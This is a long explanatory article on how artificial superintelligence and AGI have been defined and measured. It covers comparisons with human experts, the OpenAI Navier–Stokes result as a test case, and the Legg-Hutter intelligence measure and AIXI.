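# Artificial superintelligence as a subject of study: how it is defined, classified and reasoned about in advance

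## What superintelligence and artificial general intelligence mean

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence far beyond human ability across nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. The two terms come from different people and different decades, and writers disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify as either, so it helps to know whose definition is being used.

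Most writers on superintelligence start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively gave in *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, an intellect of any kind is a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to extend human thinking, quotes the next lines, where Bostrom leaves open how anyone would build it and whether it would have experiences.

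Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds" requires a margin. A program that usually beats the best human players but sometimes loses to them falls short. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, calls such a program "weakly superhuman" and one that beats everybody by a significant margin "strongly superhuman". Bostrom put no number on the margin. He also wrote only "humans", which could mean typical people or the best specialists. In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted another of Bostrom's wordings, which Wilks says Bostrom concedes is vague. That wording sets a much higher bar, because it makes the comparison with "the best current human minds".

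"Cognitive performance" limits the comparison to mental work, such as proving a theorem or planning a campaign, and to how well that work is done, regardless of method. Bostrom recalls that a special-purpose algorithm on fast processors turned out to be enough for grandmaster-level chess, which people once supposed would require a good deal of general intelligence. That algorithm's chess counts fully under a definition based on performance.

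The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes machines that are brilliant at only one thing, such as chess. The word "virtually" leaves room for exceptions, some of them unavoidable. For example, nobody can beat a careful opponent at tic-tac-toe, so the most a superintelligence could do there is play perfectly. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the idea with a diagram of 20 domains in which an imagined superintelligence outdoes a human in all but three. The definition doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed or list the domains. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, calls the definition "provocative but fuzzy" for this reason. It also argues that if the worry is a machine that improves itself, the only domains that count are the ones involved in improving intelligence. A machine hopeless at poetry could still qualify, so the relevant domains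 depend on why one is asking.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs well in only one domain, where it may be superhuman. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding that shape by experiment can take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold can't draft a letter or play chess. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses the word "savant" for such systems, and puts a protein-folding predictor in the same class as a pocket calculator. According to *AI as IA*, Bostrom allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, but "narrow AI" is the safer label because it doesn't suggest breadth that the system lacks.

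An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a single system that could, for example, run a mine, fly an aircraft, analyse intelligence reports and plan a battle, each about as well as the people who do it now. A superintelligent version of that system would run the mine better than any living engineer and also outperform the best scientists and negotiators.

The three terms involve two separate quantities, how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them, so they don't form a single scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this point in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Pocket calculators are superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, but they were general because people could ask them about anything.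 Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with those models, a view he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig published in 2023. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would reason better than today's models and learn from far less text. They could agree on every fact about current models and still disagree about AGI, because Agüera y Arcas requires only breadth, while Bach also requires efficient learning.

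### How the words arose

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question of whether machines can think too ill-defined to discuss. His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" proposed a game instead, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The game concerns a machine that can pass for human. Bostrom complains that the early AI researchers who followed Turing mostly stopped at that level too, expecting human-level machines soon but giving little thought to what might come after.

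I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is stricter than Bostrom's later definition because it covers all intellectual activities, rather than "virtually" all, and compares the machine with the cleverest person. Good added that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

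The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," wrote Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He saw four routes to it:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large networks that do the same, together with their users
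- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

In 1993, Vinge distinguished a mind that is merely fast, which he called "weak superhumanity", from one that is better, which he called "strong superhumanity". He doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none had been built when the century ended seven years later.

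The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared that new technology would upset the balance between nuclear powers. His paper describes "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". These systems can also acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace people in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. Because the definition includes systems that surpass the brain, it blurs the line between AGI and superintelligence. Gubrud thought a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably exceed it, since the machine would not tire, could use fast arithmetic and databases directly,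 and could be copied without twenty years of schooling.

A year later, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he had replaced "the best human brains" with "humans".

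Gubrud's phrase had gone unnoticed, and someone else reinvented it. Researchers who wanted to build thinking machines were then out of fashion ("people thought you were a nutcase", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel tells Musser). Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on such machines with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is real AI as well, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

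The obvious alternative to "artificial general intelligence" was "strong AI". Goertzel argues in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. He also notes that the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning, about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel was not wholly happy with "AGI" either, because no real system will ever be totally general; each will handle some kinds of problem better than others. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says the term was popularised in 2007.

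Bostrom's 2014 book made "superintelligence" the usual word for what Good had described. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach*, which argued for studying such systems before anyone can build them.

### Why the definitions leave out consciousness and motives

These definitions describe what a system can do, with the partial exception of Vinge's, which refers to "awake" computers. Gubrud wrote that his machines need not be "conscious", and Bostrom left open, in 1998 and again in 2014, whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

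The main reason is that the consequences these writers cared about follow from ability. A machine that plans battles better than a general staff changes the war whether or not it feels anything. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made the same point about films in which machines become conscious and turn on people, saying "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) quotes him and partly agrees. It argues that consciousness may make no difference to what a machine does, but that it affects whether the machine can properly be said to *know* anything.

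*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a simple program that solves calculus problems. It probably outperforms most people at calculus, yet few would call it conscious. The example is narrow, so it leaves open whether a machine could match people at everything without being conscious. A definition based on ability avoids that question, while one that required consciousness would have to answer it without an agreed test for consciousness.

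Not everyone separates intelligence from consciousness. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions from many sources, including one under which a strong AI "would have to be conscious". Agüera y Arcas finds that many people who now talk about AGI are asking whether the machine has a soul. Bostrom accepts that consciousness might matter a great deal for moral questions, presumably including how people should treat such a machine.

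The definition also excludes motives, because ability does not determine them. A chess program that can find the best move can, with a small change to its code, find the worst one instead. Bostrom generalised this into the orthogonality thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, describes the thesis as the claim that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals. If the thesis is right, an observer who knows that a machine is superintelligent can infer very little about what it will try to do.

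### Agents, benchmarks and operational definitions

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. Bostrom describes the ideal case. The agent starts with a probability for every way the world might be, and gives simpler possibilities more weight. Each new observation rules some possibilities out, and the agent shares their probability among those that remain. It also has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible world w according to how desirable that world is. For each available action a, the agent then computes

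EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here P(w | a) is the probability of world w if the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent picks the action with the highest total. Nobody can build such an agent, because there are too many possible worlds to sum over. Even if each world were only a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each permanently on or off, there would be 2 to the power of 1,000,000 worlds, more than all the computations that Bostrom expects ever to take place in the observable universe. Real agents therefore use shortcuts. In the AI industry, "agent" now has the looser sense of a language model with access to tools that works through a long task on its own. Bostrom defines superintelligence as a kind of "intellect", so his definition doesn't require an agent of either sort.

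A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another and with people. A crossword tournament can serve as one. In 2012 a program called Dr. Fill entered the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament and finished in the top quarter of an otherwise human field. It solved the puzzle that people rated hardest without an error, but did badly on a couple of unusual puzzles that required spelling answers backwards or writing them diagonally. A person who could solve the hardest puzzle would have little trouble with the unusual ones. This is a standing problem with benchmarks, because a score measures only how a system does on those tasks, and inferring general ability from it relies on experience with people, which may not apply to machines.

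An operational definition states a test whose result decides whether a term applies. Turing's game was an early attempt at one. The mission statement of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test for this, somebody would first have to decide which work to count and how to compare performance. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* cites press reports from December 2024 that described a much plainer test in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI has reached AGI only when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. That test is easier to apply but measures the wrong thing. A very popular narrow product might pass, and a machine that outdid every human scientist would fail if its owner gave its work away. Bostrom's definition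 describes roughly the right thing but supplies no test.

### Two technical terms in public use

In 2025 and 2026 the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) became common in business and politics. Meta named a new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. That September the research organisation RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that treats competition over AGI as a security problem for governments. A year later OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its Astra model, and US federal agencies had to start calling all AI "Super Intelligence", whatever its abilities. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from a US military press, opens its definition with "Superintelligence, or artificial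 general intelligence (AGI)". When investment decisions, contracts and defence policy depend on these terms, two parties can agree to the same wording but have different kinds of machine in mind.

Anyone who wants to use the terms "superintelligence" and "AGI" carefully has to answer three questions: what counts as each, what kinds of each could exist, and how anyone can know about them before there is one to examine.

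## Superintelligence defined by comparison with people

Every definition of superintelligence that compares a machine with people rests on unstated assumptions about which people, which tasks, how large a margin, and what tools and how much time the people have. For example, the claim that a machine designs bridges better than people do could mean that it beats an average engineer, the best one alive, or the best one with a firm of 500 behind her. The engineer might have a slide rule or the latest software, and an afternoon or a year. Two readers who make different assumptions can disagree about whether the same machine is superintelligent.

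Good and Bostrom named the people and the tasks, but described the margin only with an adverb ("far", "greatly") and did not mention tools or time. Two other attempts are more explicit. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divided machine intelligence into three levels, starting at the average human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June and since revised, describes the people a superintelligence would have to outperform and specifies the year of their equipment.

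| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | Margin | Tools and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" | Not stated |
| Chalmers, AI | The average human | Whatever a measure of intelligence covers | At least equal | Extra speed does not count |
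| Chalmers, AI+ | The most intelligent human | As for AI | Any lead | As for AI |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | As for AI | At least that human's lead over a mouse | As for AI |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better | 2010 technology, ten years |

The "not stated" cells matter because whether a system counts as superhuman depends on how many people it is compared with and what time and tools they have. A lot of old software is superhuman at mathematics compared with one mathematician who has a pencil and five minutes, but much less of it is compared with her whole department working for ten years.

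The column for people is also ambiguous. "Any person, however clever" could mean the best person in each field or the best single person overall. No one is an expert at everything, so a machine that only matched the experts in every field would already be more capable overall than any individual. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a machine would arguably be a form of superintelligence, although it does not meet their own threshold.

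### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls it AI++, or superintelligence, if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He wanted the levels as steps in an argument that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something like a nuclear war or a decision to stop prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. The levels suit this argument well because it depends on their being in the right order and on the last one being high enough to matter.

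These definitions work less well as tests. To apply AI+, somebody has to know who the most intelligent human is. To apply AI++, one needs a scale that can be used to measure the gap between a mouse and a person and mark off the same gap above the person. It is hard to imagine an exam that could measure both a mouse and a physicist, because anything that challenges one would be impossible or trivial for the other. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument takes intelligence to be a real property by which one can rank systems, and he proceeds as if some measure gave every system a value.

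He also assumes that speed and intelligence are separate, so making a program faster, with no other relevant change, would not make it more intelligent. A copy of an average engineer's mind that ran a thousand times faster would do nearly three years of thinking in a day and still count as plain AI. That is a reasonable choice for a philosopher interested in what kinds of mind are possible, but it leaves out the practical advantage that such a copy would give an engineering firm over its rivals.

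### The DeepMind bar

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that exceeds what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks, which rules out narrow AI such as AlphaFold. They use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they wanted superintelligence to be clearly above that. They don't draw a sharp line between the two, because intelligence is a continuum on the Legg-Hutter score, a mathematical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. They think it is enough that the two levels are far apart on that score.

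They chose groups of people as the comparison partly because one AI can run as millions of copies, and it's unclear whether those copies are one system or many. Bostrom's rule for excluding companies doesn't settle this, since a million copies of a program may or may not be a single intellect. If the copies together outperform a large organisation of experts, they meet the group standard however they are counted.

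Like DeepMind's definition, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, compares a system with a group, requiring it to outperform "collective human expertise". The essay doesn't specify the collective's size, date or deadline, and it requires better performance in "all domains", where Bostrom said "virtually all". No machine could meet that requirement if it were taken literally, because none can outperform people who already play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

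Tools caused DeepMind more trouble. Textbooks and computers let people do things they could not do otherwise, so the human level keeps rising. A machine that outperforms every accounting firm this year might not outperform the same firms with next year's software. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task. If that counts as human performance, no machine could ever exceed people, so none would qualify as a superintelligence.

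The definition limits the people in the comparison to the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform, on virtually all tasks, hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with those resources. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. According to the paper, these resources would not be enough for the group to build a superintelligence first and hand the task over to it. The history of AI supports this, since the real field started from 2010's technology and had no superintelligence in 2020.

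The definition favors the people in one respect, because it measures a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". If 200 people in a group of 10,000 would do better without the other 9,800, the comparison uses what the 200 could achieve.

That matters because effort doesn't simply add up. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Groups also lose time communicating and need tasks that can be divided. One commenter there, working from four lists of significant advances, estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000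 between 1800 and 2000. Another replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Whoever is right, matching ten thousand experts is much harder than matching one when the task is designing an airliner, but perhaps hardly any harder when it is writing a sonnet.

Comparing machines with the people of a fixed date also has a drawback. A machine built in 2040 might beat any research field of 2010 but only match the people of 2040 and their tools. It would pass the DeepMind bar even though people could still compete with it. Anyone who cares mainly about whether people can compete should compare the machine with people of its own time, using the tools they have then. Bostrom's definition of a *collective* superintelligence, a system made of many smaller intellects, works that way. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition as requiring such a system to vastly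 outstrip "any current cognitive system". "Current" meant 2014 when Bostrom wrote it, but the same wording sets a higher bar now.

### Defining superintelligence by human obsolescence

Superintelligence could also be defined by human obsolescence, without a reference group. A system would be superintelligent once adding people to it no longer helps. This compares the machine alone with the machine and people together. If the people bring no tools of their own, the definition doesn't need to specify which year's equipment they have.

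The definition has attractions, but a machine can meet it without being far more capable than people, because it requires only that people can't help the machine. A pocket calculator gains nothing from a person's help with multiplication. Similarly, people would add nothing to a machine that was very slightly faster and more accurate than any person at each step of every job. That machine would barely meet the definition, and a single copy might still do much worse than ten thousand experts working for ten years.

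The test can also wrongly exclude a superhuman machine. A machine that diagnoses illness far better than any hospital may do better still when the patient says where it hurts. Because people would still be helping, the machine would fail the test, even though it would be superhuman at diagnosis by any ordinary standard. The test is also hard to apply, because showing that people never help would require trying every useful way of involving them.

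### Putting a number on the margin

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) replaces the adverb with a formula. Its top level, superintelligence, requires a system to beat groups of human experts in every tested family of tasks, with both sides under identical constraints, including a cap on costs. (It also requires the system to keep improving itself, which has nothing to do with people.) For each family, the margin is

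m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

Here A is the system's average score, H is the experts' average score, n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation across tasks of the difference between the two scores. The system passes in that family if m reaches a set threshold, such as 2. Its coverage is the share of families in which it passes.

The formula makes the margin checkable, but it measures confidence that a lead exists and gives little information about its size. Suppose a system scores one point more than the experts on average, out of 100, and the difference typically varies by ten points from task to task. With 25 tasks, m is 1 / (10 / 5) = 0.5, and the system fails. With 400 tasks, m is 1 / (10 / 20) = 2, and the system passes, although it is no better than before. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" is vague, but it excludes a one-point lead.

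### A worked example: the Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026 OpenAI published a result that people could reasonably compare with these thresholds. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had been unable to settle whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

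OpenAI's system proved that the motion of a fluid that starts at rest can break down when a smooth force is applied to it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on closely related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, has questioned whether OpenAI drew on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies that it did, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company can't rule out an indirect connection through de-identified user data.

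Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of one agent running without a break. This is an upper estimate because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. At 2,000 working hours a year, a person would need 440 years to work that many hours. The DeepMind bar allows the human side at least 10,000 experts for ten years, or 100,000 person-years. The run used less than half a percent of those working hours.

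An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the problem, which is very roughly 100 billion words. A person talking nonstop during working hours, at 150 words a minute, would need about 5,500 years to say that many. That is twelve times the first estimate but still far below 100,000.

These figures show that the run took little effort, but the DeepMind threshold is based on results. The run would meet it only if ten thousand experts with 2010 technology, given ten years, failed to solve the problem or did clearly worse. Nobody can do that experiment, and there is evidence for either outcome.

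Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that two people had already found much of the route to the solution. By 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved a breakdown for the Euler equations, the version without viscosity, under a force that was not smooth. Their technique used no computers, so mathematicians could have carried it out with the tools of 2010. The remaining step was to get the same effect with a smooth force. As late as June 2026, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) covered new results that pointed to "a more human path forward". If two people could get that far, a whole field working for a decade might well have finished.

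But Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes" (a singularity is a breakdown of this kind). Experts in 2010 might therefore have spent their decade trying to prove that motion always stays smooth. A well-coordinated group would presumably have tried to prove both possibilities, as OpenAI did when it assigned some agents to each.

The agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on the two mathematicians' work. The imagined experts of 2010 would not have had that work. The DeepMind bar allows this difference because it limits only the people's tools. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires identical constraints, so either the agents would have to do without the work or the experts would have to get it too.

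The agents' 88 hours is about a thousandth of the ten years the experts would have. Chalmers would not count the speed itself, only whatever the agents could do that no person could do at any speed.

"Reliably" is harder to judge. OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes when that looked most promising. The agents solved one Millennium problem, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The other problems never got the same effort, so the lack of solutions to them is little evidence that the agents can't solve them.

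OpenAI's staff also chose the problem, gave the agents the system's earlier solution for the Euler equations, encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, and used the company's coding tool to pass the best ideas between groups. Meeting the obsolescence definition would require evidence that this human help made no difference, and OpenAI did not report a run without it.

Even with generous assumptions on all of these points, the run is still one task, and every definition of superintelligence in the table requires breadth. As with the crossword program Dr. Fill, success at a hard task is weaker evidence of wide ability in a machine than in a person. Metz (2026) reports in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that researchers describe AI as far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI because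 a computer can confirm that a proof is right, while nothing comparable can confirm that a peace settlement is a good one. The formula for the margin can't be applied to a single task, because one task gives no variation from which to calculate s.

A week after the result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each new achievement by saying that it never counted and naming another. He recalled that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. His complaint is justified against anyone who set the bar at one great theorem and has now withdrawn it, but the demand for breadth goes back to at least 1998, when Bostrom was already asking for "practically every field".

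## A mathematical measure of intelligence and its upper limit

If a definition of intelligence doesn't refer to people, researchers don't have to decide which people to compare a machine with, or which year's software those people may use. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", developed such a definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) rejected IQ as a model because an IQ only places a person within a group. If machines had IQs, existing machines' scores would fall whenever somebody built a better one.

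They wanted an absolute number instead. After reviewing dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

### From a phrase to a formula

At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. With fair coins, the best guess is always "one", which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

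The agent may not understand language, so it learns its goal through rewards, much as a cat learns a task through treats. The environment determines what earns a reward, so the same signal can represent winning at chess or solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter also require that the total reward in any environment never exceeds 1, which keeps long games from outweighing short ones. They write V(π, μ) for the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ.

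Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

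They measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, K. The complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of random digits has no description much shorter than itself. The length depends on the computer that runs the program, so the definition must specify a reference machine. This must be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

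Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). The agent's score, for which Legg and Hutter use the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments. In words, the Legg-Hutter score is the reward an agent can expect in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up.

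A toy version with only three environments and two agents, A and B, shows what the weights do.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.253, and B scores 0.5/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.253. With equal weights, B would average 0.73 and A 0.40. A ties with B because it does better in the simplest environment, which has the most weight. B's lead of 0.8 in the third environment adds only 0.025 to its score.

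The full score ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores badly because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter put it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions brought a reward after each observation, since that program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. A program that looks two steps ahead scores higher still. They illustrate this with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a large one. An agent that considers only the next reward will keep resting, even though two steps of rest bring less than a fifth of the reward for climbing and then sliding.

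### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score has to predict what its environment will do and plan around those predictions. For prediction it uses Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. This method considers every computable process that might be generating the data, gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), and predicts with the weighted mixture. As data arrive, it shifts weight toward the processes that predicted them well.

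Suppose the rule "count up in twos" takes 10 bits to write and the long polynomial takes 40. Both predict 2, 4, 6, 8 perfectly, so the odds stay at 2^30 to 1, about a billion to one, in favour of 10 over 58 as the next number. If it turns out to be 58, the simple rule is eliminated.

There is a strong guarantee that this works. If the true process is μ, then the mixture M contains it with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so for any data x

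M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

A common penalty for a probabilistic prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so halving that probability adds one bit. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the mixture's total penalty exceeds that of a predictor who knew μ from the start by at most K(μ) bits, however long the data run. If the process has a 100-bit program, for example, not knowing the process adds at most 100 bits in total. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) concludes from this bound that the extra penalty per observation shrinks to zero.

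AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, adds planning. It is a precise version of the ideal agent that Bostrom described, with reward in place of utility. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it in two steps. The first mixes all the environments ν into one:

ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e | a)

Here ν(e | a) is the probability that environment ν sends the observations and rewards e if the agent takes the actions a, and w(ν) is the starting weight, 2^(−K(ν)) for AIXI. The second step picks the next action:

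next action = the a that maximises Q(h, a)

Q(h, a) is AIXI's expected reward under the mixture if it takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on. In the slide game, AIXI would climb as soon as it had enough evidence that sliding brings a reward.

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score because it is defined to maximise expected reward in the mixture of environments, which is what the score measures. It need not be the best agent in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car run by AIXI, since it would start out knowing nothing about roads. A system built for driving would drive far better but do worse at almost everything else.

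Later work has weakened several stronger claims for AIXI. Hutter proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then proved that *every* agent is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a computable environment that gives the first maximum reward forever once their actions differ and gives the second none, so neither agent can do at least as well as the other in every environment.

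AIXI also doesn't learn to act optimally in every computable environment. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never find out what reward it would have received for other actions.

### Why nobody can run it

No program can compute K for every string. To find the shortest program that prints a string, one would have to run all the shorter ones and see what they print. Some run forever, and no method can always distinguish these from slow programs that eventually stop.

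A better algorithm can't get around this, because perfect universal prediction is incomputable. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) restates an old argument for this. For any predictor that runs on a real computer, a second program can run the predictor, check which bit it predicts as more likely to come next, and output the other bit. The predictor will get every bit of this sequence wrong, even though the program that generates it is hardly longer than the predictor's own.

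A program can approximate some incomputable quantities by repeatedly improving its answer. It eventually gets as close as anyone likes, but it can't determine how close it is. Hutter described AIXI as approximable in this way in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). He and Leike corrected this in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), which proves that no such program can approximate AIXI, although one can approximate a version that comes within any chosen margin of optimal. Choosing the exact best action can require deciding between two nearly tied actions, and no amount of computing is guaranteed to settle which is better.

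Even the reachable version takes far too much computation to run by brute force. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so allowing programs ten bits longer means running about a thousand times as many.

### The choice of reference machine

The score depends on the choice of reference machine, although it was meant to be absolute. Suppose that on another machine the first environment in the table takes 3 bits and the second takes 2, while the agents and their rewards stay the same. A now scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.166, and B scores 0.5/8 + 0.8/4 + 0.9/32 = 0.291. The agents were tied on the original machine, but B clearly wins on this one because the lengths of two programs each changed by one bit.

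Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change like this. They relied partly on a theorem that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But each bit of change in K doubles or halves a weight, so ten bits can change it by a factor of 1,024. Because all scores lie between 0 and 1, the theorem gives very little protection against changes in the rankings.

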